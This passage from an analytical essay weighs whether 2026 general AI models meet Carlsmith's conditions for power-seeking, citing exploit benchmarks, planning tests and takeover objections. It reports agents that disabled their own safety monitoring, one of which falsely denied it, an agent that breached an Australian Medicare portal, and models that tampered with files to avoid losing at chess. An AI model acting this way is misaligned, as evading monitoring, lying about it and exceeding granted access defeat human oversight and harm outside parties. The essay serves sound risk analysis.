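GPT-6.2 had not entirely replaced specialised models, which helped supply the sequences and choose the candidates. The results also do not show that it designs proteins better than the best human experts with the same tools. Like AlphaFold's predictions, a protein that attaches to its target is only an early step towards a drug. The result matters for the threshold mainly because GPT-6.2 combines biological skill with broad knowledge of the world, which no protein model in the earlier comparison did.

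### Hacking

In April 2026 Anthropic released a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organisations because it was so good at hacking. They were given access so that they could secure their software. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and found a real jump in exploiting software flaws, about seven months ahead of the previous trend, but no clear practical gain in discovering them.

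This is roughly the reverse of a fuzzer, which finds flaws but can't exploit them. Exploiting a flaw is the step that gives an attacker access to a computer, so Mythos's improvement matters more for power than a similar improvement at finding crashes would.

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reported that the model scored higher than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on two tests of turning known flaws into working attacks. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, compared with 78.5 per cent for Sol, and 42.4 per cent on ExploitGym, compared with 30.3 per cent. Both tests were run without the safeguards that customers' versions have. OpenAI acknowledged concerns that the models might have seen some of the flaws in training, which would inflate the scores.

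Neither test compares Astra with the best human hackers, so a perfect score doesn't show superhuman skill. Both tests also give Astra the flaw to exploit, and exploiting a flaw is only one step in an attack. Still, hacking is probably the power-granting skill in which general models are closest to meeting Carlsmith's condition, because software can carry out nearly every step of an attack.

### OpenAI's agent incidents

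According to Fortune, OpenAI had published 19 cases in which its AI agents misbehaved by mid-October 2026, most of them from May or June. In the best-known case, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that the government did not learn of the breach until September. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable", and the government began to prepare tougher rules for AI.

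On 20 October OpenAI described two more cases, which ABC News covered in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). The agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one of them then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation, but suggested a possibly "benign" one, that the agents might simply have pursued their tasks too persistently.

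The Medicare breach is good evidence about means of action, because the portal belonged to another country's government and so the effects reached well beyond the company running the agent. The breach is weaker evidence of power-seeking, since an agent might enter a system just to get information for its task.

The monitoring cases come closer to what Carlsmith fears. An agent that people can't observe has more options, which is power in his sense, and a false denial would help it keep that advantage. If OpenAI's benign explanation is right, the agents treated monitoring as an obstacle to a task and did not value freedom from it for its own sake. But instrumental convergence predicts this kind of behaviour, so the behaviour would not be much safer even though the motives would be less sinister.

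### The four questions for general models

The leading general models work in several domains that grant power, including science and hacking, and they do a much larger share of the work in those domains than AlphaFold or a fuzzer does.

There is good evidence that general models plan. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96 per cent of the levels. It wrote down the mechanics of each game as logical rules and used its own shorthand to track the position and plan its actions. Unlike MuZero, which needs separate training for each game, Astra built its model of each game while playing it.

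General models have world models that include people and institutions. Current language models can give detailed answers to Carlsmith's test questions about gaining computing power and resisting being switched off. General agents can also use what they know to plan, because the same model holds the knowledge and chooses the actions, unlike in Cicero. Language models used knowledge from outside the game when they tampered with files to avoid losing to Stockfish.

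What they can do depends on what people connect them to, but the Medicare case suggests that the limits operators intend do not always hold.

The answer to three of the four questions is yes for general agents, compared with only one for chess engines. The remaining uncertainty is mostly about whether general agents are good enough at whole tasks in domains where skill brings power.

### The case that they meet Carlsmith's conditions

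Carlsmith's list of power-granting tasks includes scientific research, of which mathematics is a part, and a general model has now proved a theorem that the best mathematicians had failed to prove for more than 150 years. If that proof counts, a model can have advanced capability even if it is weak at chess, mediocre at office work and clumsy at persuasion, because one field is enough.

Many copies of a model can also meet the condition together, since a company can run thousands of them and a group may complete a task that a single copy would fail. The planning and awareness conditions are broad as well. On this reading, some models of late 2026 are above the threshold in mathematics and may be close to it in hacking.

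### The case that they do not

The first objection is that a model can produce a brilliant result without being able to do a whole job. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's overall index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Models that can help settle famous problems may still fall short at ordinary research work, such as deciding what to investigate and noticing when a result looks wrong.

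This is a strong reason to doubt that AI has automated research in general, but a weaker reason to deny that a model meets the condition in one field, because Carlsmith doesn't require a model to be a good employee in every field.

Reliability is another problem. Suppose a plan has three steps, and a model has a 42.4 per cent chance of completing each one on a single try, which is Astra's average success rate on ExploitGym tasks. With one try at each step, the model completes all three about 8 per cent of the time (0.424³). With three independent tries at each, it completes all three about 53 per cent of the time. Unreliable models can therefore do well when failed attempts do no harm, as in mathematics. But in an attempt to take power, a failed step may alert the people who can stop it.

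### The argument from uneven skills

A broader objection is that developers will correct a general model's flaws at the jobs they sell it for, but leave it with serious flaws at conquering the world, which nobody trains it to do. Stockfish's developers, for example, correct flaws that lose chess games and have no reason to correct its inability to do anything else. Similarly, Bobby Fischer's belief in wild conspiracy theories did not weaken his chess. A takeover would involve many difficult steps against people who can respond, so a single bad flaw could ruin it.

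The objection also implies that there would be warnings. If flawed systems are much more common than capable ones, some flawed systems should try something harmful and fail, and people would respond with closer monitoring and stricter rules. Australia's reaction to the Medicare breach fits that pattern, though nothing suggests that the agent was attempting a takeover.

The usual reply is that developers do train models in most of the skills a takeover would require. They want AI that can plan strategy, protect and test computer networks, do research, manage large organisations and persuade customers. These skills overlap with taking power much more than chess does. A flaw that would ruin a takeover might also ruin a large business project, in which case developers would try to remove it.

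Defenders of the objection answer that specialists will stay ahead, just as the winner of a triathlon is rarely the best swimmer, cyclist or runner. Chess supports them, since Stockfish still plays far better than any general model. A general model that tried to take over would have to outdo specialised AI systems working for people, as well as the people themselves. But it wouldn't have to be the best at everything if it could run specialised programs itself, such as Stockfish, which anyone can download.

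The history of chess ratings also suggests that uneven abilities are a poor long-term safeguard. GPT-5.5 played barely better than a random mover, and within months other general models were playing like strong club players. It would be risky to assume that a weakness at long-term planning or deception will last, so unevenness is a much better reason to discount takeover risk from the models of 2026 than from their successors.

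### What meeting the conditions would mean

The leading models seem to meet the planning condition and, at least in part, the strategic awareness condition. Whether they have advanced capability depends on how much power mathematics confers and how much human guidance a model can receive and still count as automating the work. Carlsmith's definition is too imprecise to settle either question.

Meeting Carlsmith's conditions would not imply that a takeover is likely, and he never presented them as sufficient for catastrophe. His argument also requires such systems to seek power in ways nobody intended, and to succeed on a scale that people can't reverse. An agent that breaches a health portal or weakens its own monitoring is some evidence that systems will seek power this way. It is very little evidence that they would succeed on that scale, since the government called the breach's direct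 effects minor and OpenAI discovered and reported the weakened monitoring.
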